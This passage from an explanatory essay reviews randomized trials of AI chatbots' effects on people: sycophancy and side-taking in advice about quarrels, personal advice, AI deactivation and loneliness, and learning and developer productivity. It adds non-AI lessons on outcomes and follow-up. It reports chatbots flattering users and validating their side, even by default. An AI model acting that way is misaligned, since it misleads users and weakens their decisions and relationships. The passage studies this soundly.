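The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which are closest to ordinary use. People know much more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one, and may have made up their minds long before the experiment. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of those who got critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got supportive replies. A letter is slightly closer to real behavior than a rating, although the researchers treated this result as exploratory.

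The experiment on warmth separated warmth from support, which usually occur together. The researchers assigned people to one of four replies: warm and supportive, warm and critical, machine-like and supportive, or machine-like and critical. Support made people more confident that they were right, whether or not the reply was warm, and warmth made no significant difference. Making a chatbot less warm would probably not remove the effect if it still took the user's side.

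None of these experiments had a neutral group. When the researchers tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Tappin notes that in one experiment, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to respond as someone who found the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would choose such an adviser when they want advice about a quarrel. The difference of 0.49 could have arisen because support made people less willing to apologize, because criticism made them more willing, or both.

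Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a further experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model in its default form, with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who had the challenging one felt they learned more, and they wrote longer, more detailed messages. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

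This suggests that a chatbot can affect people as a flattering one does even without instructions to flatter them. But the study lasted one conversation, and long messages don't necessarily mean good decisions, because a user may write more to defend herself against criticism. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the default model made people think less than they would have on their own.

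### When sycophantic advice weakened first impressions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who had no conversation. They recruited 1,510 Americans, each of whom did ten of 30 tasks that social scientists often study, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot resembled ChatGPT. The other had instructions to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning.

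Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic chatbot. In every task, the ordinary chatbot agreed with people more than it disagreed.

The researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up. If a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they already favor, this gap should grow.

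| Before the decision | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
|---|---|
| No conversation | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. After the conversation, people leaning toward giving a lot gave less, and those leaning toward giving little gave more. The more sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change the gap compared with no conversation. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent thought a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

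The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three of the tasks allowed only two choices, so people who became slightly more careless could have narrowed the gap without learning anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how certain people were, the average effect fell to 0.13 SD but was still toward convergence. Carelessness also would not explain why accuracy rose by 0.12 SD in tasks with a correct answer.

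In tasks without a correct answer, a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. Someone who meant to be generous but gave less after talking to a chatbot may or may not have made a better decision. Participants felt more confident that they had made the right choice, but people can also feel confident after bad advice.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparisons match. Cheng and colleagues compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots allow a similar comparison:

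1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19 SD

When the AI was more sycophantic, people stayed closer to their first leaning, much as people in the other experiments became surer that they were right. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the group that had no conversation with the AI, they might have reported only that sycophancy pushes people's views apart. They point out that Cheng and colleagues did not compare consulting AI with deciding without it. A chatbot that takes users' side could leave them more willing to apologize than if they had brooded alone, but less willing than if they had heard criticism.

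The subject matter may explain some of the rest. A chatbot can have more information than the user about taxes or investments, so even slanted advice may contain something useful. When a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot receives only one side and has no access to what the friend was thinking. Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The narrowing in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was about as large in moral tasks as in others, but the moral tasks involved small sums of money and strangers, so nobody had to admit having hurt a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity.

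The advice may also have been more slanted in one study than in the other. More than a third of the considerations raised by Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot went against the user's leaning. Cheng and colleagues' supportive chatbot took the user's side throughout, although it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

Another possibility is that people expect flattery and allow for it. A user who knows that her chatbot praises every plan can infer from mild praise that her plan has problems. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than less frequent users, which fits this explanation. But frequent users differ from others in many ways, and they may just be better at asking chatbots for information.

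A direct test would assign people with real quarrels to use no chatbot, an ordinary one, one that takes their side or one that is critical. Ibrahim and colleagues used four similar groups (no AI, neutral, sycophantic and challenging) in their three-week trial.

### Advice from AI, compared with a chat about hobbies

Talking to a responsive chatbot may improve someone's mood even if its advice is useless. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the conversation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the experiment described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,302 people in Britain each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to talk about their hobbies. They contacted everyone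 again two to three weeks later.

About 76 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60 percent of the control group, who had presumably received advice on their hobbies. The difference of 16 percentage points suggests much less influence than the 76 percent would alone. Some people may say they followed advice out of politeness, or because the chatbot suggested what they already planned to do, and the control group shows roughly how common such answers are.

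Getting advice temporarily lowered well-being compared with talking about hobbies, but there was no difference by the follow-up. The drop is weak evidence of bad advice, since most people would probably feel worse after discussing their health problems for 20 minutes than after discussing gardening. The lack of a lasting difference is more informative because it suggests that one session of advice brought no extra benefit, on average, over a pleasant chat. Both groups used AI, so the trial cannot show whether either was better off than people who had no conversation.

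The researchers also tested eight versions of the chatbot by combining three changes: extra safety instructions, more specific suggestions, and access to the person's details. Only access to personal details reliably made people more likely to follow the advice, raising the rate from 74 to 78 percent. People whose chatbot had these details also reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not. The trial can therefore support a developer's decision to personalize advice while giving little support to the claim that the advice improves people's lives.

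### Taking AI away

People who have never used a chatbot are getting hard to recruit, and those who remain may be unusual. Researchers can instead ask users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

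Loneliness fell 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the control group. This is a small difference, and a 95 percent interval around it would run from about 0.01 to 0.19. People who gave up AI also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or hours worked.

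Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. But only about 8 percent explicitly described turning to people for something they would have sought from AI, and 42 percent noticed little or no change in their social lives.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 made people less lonely, because the two studies made different comparisons. That experiment compared a friendly conversation with watching videos or sitting alone, while Zhao and colleagues compared two weeks of ordinary use with whatever people did instead. A chatbot can comfort someone one evening and still leave them with less human contact if they ask it questions that would have started conversations with colleagues.

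A developer also cannot tell from the result what to change, because the participants gave up flattery, useful answers and screen time at once. And stopping for two weeks is not the reverse of having started, since a person who has just given up AI for a study may make a special effort to see friends, and that effort might fade in a month.

### Asking people what they want before assigning them

People who choose to confide in a chatbot may benefit more from it than people who would rather talk to a person. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled an important emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to share it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation. Participants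 knew whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and both kinds of partner had instructions to be supportive.

People rated AI support as better than human support only if they had chosen AI. An experiment that did not ask about preferences would have mixed the two groups together. Suppose AI support raises satisfaction by 0.4 points among people who choose it and lowers it by 0.2 points among people who do not, and each group makes up half of the trial. The average effect is

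0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1.

This figure would underestimate the benefit of an app that people choose freely, and would not show the harm to patients whose clinic replaces its counselors with a chatbot.

The human in these experiments was another participant, an untrained stranger, so the study does not show how AI compares with a friend. The researchers left out conversations in which either person sent fewer than three messages. After all exclusions, the analysis kept about 89 percent of those assigned to AI but only about 78 percent of those assigned to a human. Strangers sometimes stop replying, and leaving out those conversations probably makes human support look better than it was.

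The ratings are also opinions about the conversation, and people may tend to approve of what they chose. Talking with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Researchers who ask for preferences only at the end of a trial could therefore mistake a preference the chatbot caused for a reason people had for using it.

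### When people do not follow the assignment

People in a control group can open a chatbot in another tab, and people who have promised to give up AI may use it to meet a deadline. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 81 percent of the two-week group who completed the final survey had fully complied, compared with 92 percent of the one-day group. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but had to trust participants about other assistants on their phones. People in the two-week group would lose an $80 bonus if they broke the rules, which gave them a reason to comply but also to hide any violations.

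Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did. This preserves the benefit of random assignment but usually makes the effect look smaller. Analyzing only the people who complied is less safe because they are no longer a random group. Those who didn't comply may have been lonelier or busier.

Researchers can then estimate the effect on people who changed their behavior because of the assignment. Suppose that 80 percent of a chatbot group use the chatbot for their quarrels, 10 percent of the control group find a similar one anyway, and the groups end up 4.2 points apart in closeness to their friends. The estimate is

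4.2 ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 6 points.

The calculation assumes that the assignment affects people only by changing whether they use the chatbot. The assumption would fail if people in the control group felt annoyed at missing out.

Dropout is harder to correct for. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 26 percent of the one-day group had left by the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. The one-day group stood to earn a bonus of less than $6, so they had less reason to stay. If those who left had busier social lives, the remaining controls would look lonelier and the trial would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Adjusting for the difference in dropout gave similar results, but the researchers could adjust only for characteristics they had measured.

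Developers testing two versions of a chatbot can switch the version without asking users to do anything. They should still assign each user to one version for the whole trial, because advice about a quarrel on Monday may still influence what the user does on Friday. Conlon and Schwardmann could let the same person try several chatbots because their tasks were short and unrelated, and they found no sign that earlier conversations changed the effect of later ones.

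### When people can tell which version they have

Drug trials often use a dummy pill so that patients do not know which treatment they are getting, but people who give up ChatGPT for two weeks know they have done so. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial may have guessed that the researchers expected AI to harm their social lives, and answered accordingly. Asking the control group to stop for one day made the groups' experiences a little more alike, but stopping for 14 days is a bigger intervention.

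A change in one behavior is easier to hide. Participants will notice whether a chatbot agrees with them, but they don't have to be told that other people have a different chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the supportive and critical replies as about equally objective, so many may not have realized that the supportive ones were biased. Conlon and Schwardmann told people that chatbots might differ in style, but not that the study was about sycophancy.

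Knowing about the flattery may not protect people from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw no label, and others saw a note that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the harm this could do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A trial of side-taking can therefore still be useful if some participants work out what is happening. Researchers can ask participants at the end which version they think they had, and check whether the effect is confined to those who guessed correctly.

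### Assigning people to a suspected harm

Researchers who suspect that a chatbot damages friendships need a good reason to give it to anyone. One possible reason is that people already use it. Cheng and colleagues matched their supportive chatbot to the behavior of commercial systems, so participants saw nothing they could not have found at home. Psychological debriefing became part of standard emergency procedures before anyone had tested it in a randomized trial, which exposed far more people to a possible harm than a trial would have.

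This argument is weaker than it looks because a participant might not have asked a chatbot about this quarrel if the researchers had not invited her to, and she may trust it more because a university is involved. Researchers can often avoid the problem by removing the suspected harm instead of adding it. They could recruit people who already ask a chatbot for relationship advice, leave half of them with their usual version, and give the others one that also asks about the friend's point of view. Nobody would then get a more sycophantic chatbot than before. Zhao and colleagues' trial worked this way, although taking away a useful tool also has drawbacks.

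A trial that does expose people to something new can limit the danger. Luettgau and colleagues restricted theirs to a single conversation, told participants to treat the advice with caution, and gave everyone information about mental health support. A second AI model, trained on the judgments of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors, checked each message before the participant saw it and had harmful ones rewritten. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The filter was sensible, but it meant the trial tested a slightly safer chatbot than the one the public was using.

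Consent is difficult when the trial depends on people not knowing exactly what it is testing. Researchers can say beforehand that chatbots may differ and may give poor advice, let people leave at any time without losing their payment, and explain everything afterward. The study of warning labels is a reason not to rely too heavily on that explanation, because if a warning before the conversation does not weaken the chatbot's influence, an explanation after it may not either. It would be better to end the session by asking participants to consider the other person's side and advising them not to act on the chatbot's verdict.

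Most trials exclude people in crisis, and should stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. These rules protect the people most likely to be harmed, but also keep them out of the results. A chatbot's developer cannot use a good average result to argue that the chatbot is safe for people with suicidal thoughts or delusions if the trial excluded them.

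## Outcomes that do not rest on anyone's opinion

Random assignment makes groups comparable, but researchers still have to choose which outcomes to compare. If they compare opinions, a treatment that changes only opinions will seem to work. In one well-known case, the helpers were convinced by evidence that their own belief had produced.

In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak, often because of autism, while that person types. People whom staff had thought unable to read seemed to write whole sentences. A typed message could change where someone lived or what medication they took, and some messages accused relatives of abuse, so it mattered whether the person or the helper was writing.

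### Testing who was typing

In 1991, staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State learned facilitated communication (FC) and began using it with people with autism. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) then tested the center's 12 most capable typists with nine of their helpers. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on a website critical of FC, the researchers expected to find at least some genuine messages, and the helpers firmly believed in the method.

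The typist and the helper sat at a table with a screen that hid each one's picture of a familiar object from the other. The typist had to name or describe their own picture. The researchers varied what the helper saw and did, and judges who did not know the method scored the answers.

| The helper's part | Result |
|---|---|
| Steadied the typist's hand but saw no picture | No correct names |
| Gave encouragement without touching the typist | No correct names |
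| Steadied the hand and saw the same picture | Some correct names |
| Steadied the hand and saw a different picture | The only correct names were for the helper's picture |

For example, if the typist saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the pair might type "cup" but never "key". Defenders of the method object that people with autism may struggle to find words under pressure, which could explain blank or garbled answers but not how a typist named a picture that only the helper had seen.

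The result did not depend on the screen either. In a 1993 test, Szempruch and Jacobson showed each of 23 people a picture while the helper was out of the room, then had the helper return and the pair type in their usual setting. None of the 23 named the picture accurately, according to the abstract reprinted on the Behaviorist Book Club website. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) found that the 21 people they tested showed no unexpected ability to read or communicate after 20 hours of training.

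The helpers do not seem to have been lying. In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi cite evidence that helpers are unaware of writing the messages and are surprised to learn it. In everyday use, the helper usually hears the question and knows what a sensible answer would be, so a good answer could come from either person. The helper also feels the hand move toward the right key and cannot easily tell who moved it.

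Asking the typist would not have settled the matter, because the reply would have come through the helper. Before the test, all 12 typists had typed, with their helpers' support, that they agreed to take part in showing that the method was real. More experience made the problem worse, because every sensible message looked like another success.

### Prison visits that everyone liked

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten teenagers away from crime with aggressive talks about life in prison. A 1979 television documentary about the program, Scared Straight, reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months. The documentary had no control group, but more than 30 jurisdictions copied the program. The visits were cheap, appealed to people who wanted to be tough on crime, and gave prisoners a chance to do some good.

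Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed nine trials of such visits in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*. In three of the trials, opinions or self-reports were favorable to the visits while official records were unfavorable.

| Trial | Opinions and self-reports | Official records, visitors compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
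| Illinois | Participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported the program | 17 and 12 percent had new contact with police |
| California | Visitors had better attitudes on all eight measures | 81 and 67 percent were arrested |
| Texas | Visitors reported less delinquency than controls | 36 to 39 percent and 28 percent had new offenses on record |

None of these three differences in official records was statistically significant by itself. But in all seven trials with usable records, reoffending was more common after a visit. When the trials were combined, the odds of offending were about 1.7 times as high with a visit as without one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.13 to 2.62 under the more cautious of two methods.

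Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 1.7 times the odds is less than 1.7 times the risk. If 28 percent of teenagers would offend without a visit, as in the Texas control group, the calculation is

odds without a visit: 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39

odds with a visit: 0.39 × 1.7 = 0.66

risk with a visit: 0.66 ÷ 1.66 = 0.40, or 40 percent.

That would mean about 12 more offenders for every 100 teenagers who visit a prison.

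Cochrane dates the most recent version of this review, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, to 2022, but the searches ended in December 2011 and found no new trials. All nine trials date from 1967 to 1992, and most do not explain how they randomized people. In New Jersey, where the difference was largest, three of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them correctly. Without that trial and another with many no-shows, the odds of offending were still 1.68 times as high, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.58. The later re-examination of suspect treatments in Scientific American also concluded that Scared Straight was more likely to harm than to help. There is strong evidence that the visits fail to prevent crime and somewhat weaker evidence that they increase it, though even the weaker evidence is much better than parents'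 reports of satisfaction.

### Choosing an outcome that belief cannot change

Both cases support measuring an outcome that neither the helper nor the person being helped can influence just by believing in the help. The helpers' belief could change what a pair typed, but not which picture was on the other side of the screen. A teenager who admired the prisoners could give the program a glowing review, but that would not remove an arrest from the record.

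Arrest records miss crimes that nobody detects, and police may watch some teenagers more closely than others. In a randomized trial, however, these errors should affect both groups about equally, whereas enthusiasm for a program mainly affects those who attended it. If belief in the program had led teenagers to commit fewer crimes, the records would have correctly shown a benefit. The rule is meant to exclude beliefs that change the measurement without changing the behavior.

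Some outcomes, such as loneliness, exist only in a person's experience, so researchers have to ask about them. But they can often add stronger evidence. For example, in a trial of chatbot advice about quarrels, a woman might say she is willing to make amends with a friend. The friend's account, given without knowing which chatbot she used, would be better evidence than her statement.

### Better practice and worse exams

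*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a chatbot that helped with homework-style problems. The trial, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and students practiced on assigned problems and then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Independent graders marked the practice and the exam, and both scores counted toward students' grades.

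Students were randomly assigned one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only textbooks and class notes. The second also had GPT Base, which resembled the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers. The table sets the textbook group's scores at 100. The last column comes from *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026).

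| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | What students thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 | |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 | They had learned as much as the others |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 | They had done better than the others |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have adopted either chatbot. The exam scores showed that GPT Base did harm and GPT Tutor was no better than a textbook. Asking the students would not have corrected the mistake, because both chatbot groups overestimated how much they had gained.

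Most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer, and its answers were right only 51 percent of the time. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, so students would copy fewer wrong methods, but they would also have less reason to check the answers. The trial cannot show which of these changes matters more. GPT Tutor both gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the trial also cannot show which of the two prevented the loss.

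A much larger study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), found the same pattern outside an experiment. It followed 26,811 students in one Chinese county as they began using AI at different times. Six months after starting, students' homework scores were 18 percent higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their closed-book exam scores were 20 percent lower. The students chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, which could explain part of the drop. The loss was concentrated among the 81 percent of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously quickly. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

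### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers for a trial at Anthropic. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

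The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic. The "17% lower" in its summary refers to percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74 SD, but the sample was so small that a 95 percent interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

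The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors while working and probably learned from fixing them. They also reported learning more, so people's impressions agreed with the test in this trial, but researchers need the test to know when such impressions are right.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent, nearly as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable developers may have been the ones who asked about concepts.

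Later experiments found conflicting average effects. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41 percent of students who had used AI could not recall a single line of their submitted code two days later, compared with 4 percent of those who had worked without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI while studying raised scores on a later AI-free test by 0.27 SD. A smaller gain remained after a week. People with access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, which may have inflated the 0.27 SD gain.

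AI can probably help people learn when it explains things and hinder them when it does the work for them. The review reports the same pattern in Contractor and Reyes's trial, where the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. In most of these studies, though, people chose how to use the AI. A stronger test would randomly assign people to one of two equally accurate assistants, one that explains and one that supplies answers.

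### Whether AI made developers faster

People can also misjudge how long their own work takes. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but as Dubach (2026) notes, they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they would take about 71 minutes and think they had taken 48.

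These results apply to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It began in August 2025, after AI agents that can do longer tasks on their own had become more common.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
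| Ten who returned from the original trial | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| 47 new developers | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either task took.

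*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6 percent overall, and by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Their forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, even though developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time.

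In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR is cautious about both figures. It looked closely at seven people who had given very high estimates of value. It could see the resulting work in two of those cases, and concluded that both people were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

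The 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence of the effect of current AI. METR thinks that developers in early 2026 were probably working faster with AI than a year before, and models have improved greatly since then. We cannot tell from these experiments how much time the newest models save. The mismatch between developers' beliefs and the measured times is still a good reason to time their work, but it may no longer be 39 percentage points.

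### How a proxy fails

A practice score is a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for what researchers really want to know. Before AI, a student's homework score was a fair proxy for skill because the student had to use that skill to earn it. An assistant adds a second source of marks:

homework score = the student's contribution + the assistant's contribution.

If the student's part falls from 60 to 50 while the assistant adds 35, the score rises to 85 and the teacher sees an improvement.

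Speed can also be a poor proxy for valuable work when the task itself matters little. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The AI may save them many hours compared with building it by hand, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project, and without AI they might sensibly never have built it.

Showing that people who score higher on a proxy also do better on the real outcome is not enough to validate the proxy, though researchers often check proxies this way. The invented scores below are for a weaker and a stronger student in each group of a trial.

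| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker student without AI | 40 | 40 |
| Stronger student without AI | 60 | 60 |
| Weaker student with AI | 70 | 32 |
| Stronger student with AI | 90 | 50 |

In both groups, the student with the higher practice score also has the higher exam score. Yet AI raises the average practice score from 50 to 80 and lowers the average exam score from 50 to 41. The California trial of prison visits may have had the same problem. Teenagers with better attitudes toward the law may well offend less, but the program improved attitudes without reducing arrests.

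A better check is to measure both the proxy and the real outcome in a randomized trial, and see whether a change that improves one also improves the other. The practice scores in Bastani and colleagues' trial fail this check, because students with GPT Base scored higher than students with the textbook in practice but lower on the exam. If a proxy passes for several different changes, a developer can use it to test similar ones quickly. The developer should repeat the full check when the model or its use changes, since a proxy that tracked the real outcome when the model only corrected spelling may stop tracking it when the model starts writing whole essays.

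Measuring the real outcome also requires safeguards. In early versions of Shen and Tamkin's trial, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) compares records from an unsupervised programming site with entry to contests where supervisors prohibit AI. Programmers with very different skills can produce the same work with AI, and the supervised contests appear to help distinguish them.

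Even a supervised test is usually a proxy for a later outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after a task may not predict a developer's long-term skill. The quiz is still a better measure of that skill than the finished program, which the assistant may have written.

### If the tool is always there

One objection to all these unaided tests is that it may not matter how well people do without a tool they will always have. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dyslexic student who asked how much spelling people still need to learn when AI can correct it. An unaided spelling test could record a harm that makes little difference to that student's life.

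The usual reply is that people need the skill to catch the tool's mistakes. An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, compares AI with autopilot. US aviation regulators advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors also supports this reply, because developers must be able to find errors to supervise code that an AI has written.

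How strong this reply is depends on how often the tool fails. Suppose an assistant makes 5 mistakes in every 100 tasks. Someone who learned the work without it catches 80 percent of them, and someone who always relied on it catches 30 percent. The mistakes that remain are

5 × 0.20 = 1 per 100 tasks for the first person

5 × 0.70 = 3.5 per 100 tasks for the second.

If the assistant makes only one mistake in 1,000 tasks, the figures fall to 0.02 and 0.07 per 100 tasks. A skilled person working alone might make 4 mistakes per 100 tasks, so even the second person would do better with the assistant than an expert would without it. So for many everyday tasks, the objection gets stronger as AI improves, though it gets weaker if the remaining mistakes are harder to notice or if a single one could kill someone.

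Researchers can directly test whether a skill lost through AI use matters for a job. They could train one group with AI and another without, then give both groups the assistant and plant realistic mistakes in some of its answers. They would measure the quality of the final work, including how many mistakes got through. If the two groups did equally well, the lost skill would not have mattered for that job.

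The result would not settle the matter for someone who has to work alone. The students in China cannot use an assistant in the closed-book exams that determine which high school or college will admit them. Before choosing the test, researchers should find out whether people will have the tool when they need the skill.

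## How long to follow people

Researchers can choose the right outcome and still miss a harm by measuring it too soon. A friendship may take months to weaken, and researchers found the apparent harms of one program for boys only thirty years after it ended.

### Thirty years after the counselors left

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, set up the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to test whether a devoted adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police suggested nearly 2,000 boys from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities. Psychologists rated them on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and matched 650 boys aged 5 to 13 into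 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. The program took average boys as well as difficult ones, so that joining it would not mark a boy as a delinquent.

From June 1939, counselors visited the treated boys about twice a month. Besides the family help and summer camps, they offered tutoring and trips and encouraged the boys to go to church. The boys stayed in the program for an average of 5.5 years, and wartime shortages ended it in 1945. The control group received no special services.

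Researchers have followed up the participants four times, and the table gives one result from each. Most of the figures come from Welsh, Zane and colleagues' (2022) history of the study, in *Cohort Profile*.

| Follow-up | Years after the program | Outcome | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3 | Had appeared in court (of 325 in each group) | 96 | 92 |
| 1956 | 11 | Convicted of a serious crime (of 253 in each group) | 107 | 95 |
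| 1975–1976 | 30 | At least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78 percent | 67 percent |
| 2016–2018 | 72 | Had died (of 253 in each group) | 231 | 215 |

People involved in the first follow-up thought benefits would probably appear as the boys matured, but none had appeared by 1956. If the research had stopped then, the program would have seemed useless but harmless, because neither of the first two differences was statistically significant.

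The criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced 480 of 506 men in the mid-1970s. According to Gottfredson's summary, most of the treated men who answered a questionnaire said the program had helped them, but equal numbers of treated and control men had been convicted of a crime, and 9.5 percent of each group had died.

The differences that did appear favored the control group. Treated men with a criminal record were more likely to have committed several crimes. The treated men who had died did so six years earlier on average, and those who had been in mental hospitals had more serious diagnoses. Treated men also reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, and 29 percent had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43 percent of controls.

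McCord suggested, among other explanations, that the boys may have come to depend on help and resented losing it, or that the counselors may have raised hopes that adult life then disappointed. She later found that treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages, which gives some support to the second explanation. Under both explanations, much of the harm would come after the counselors had left, so measurements taken in 1945 could not have tested them.

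### How much of the harm was real

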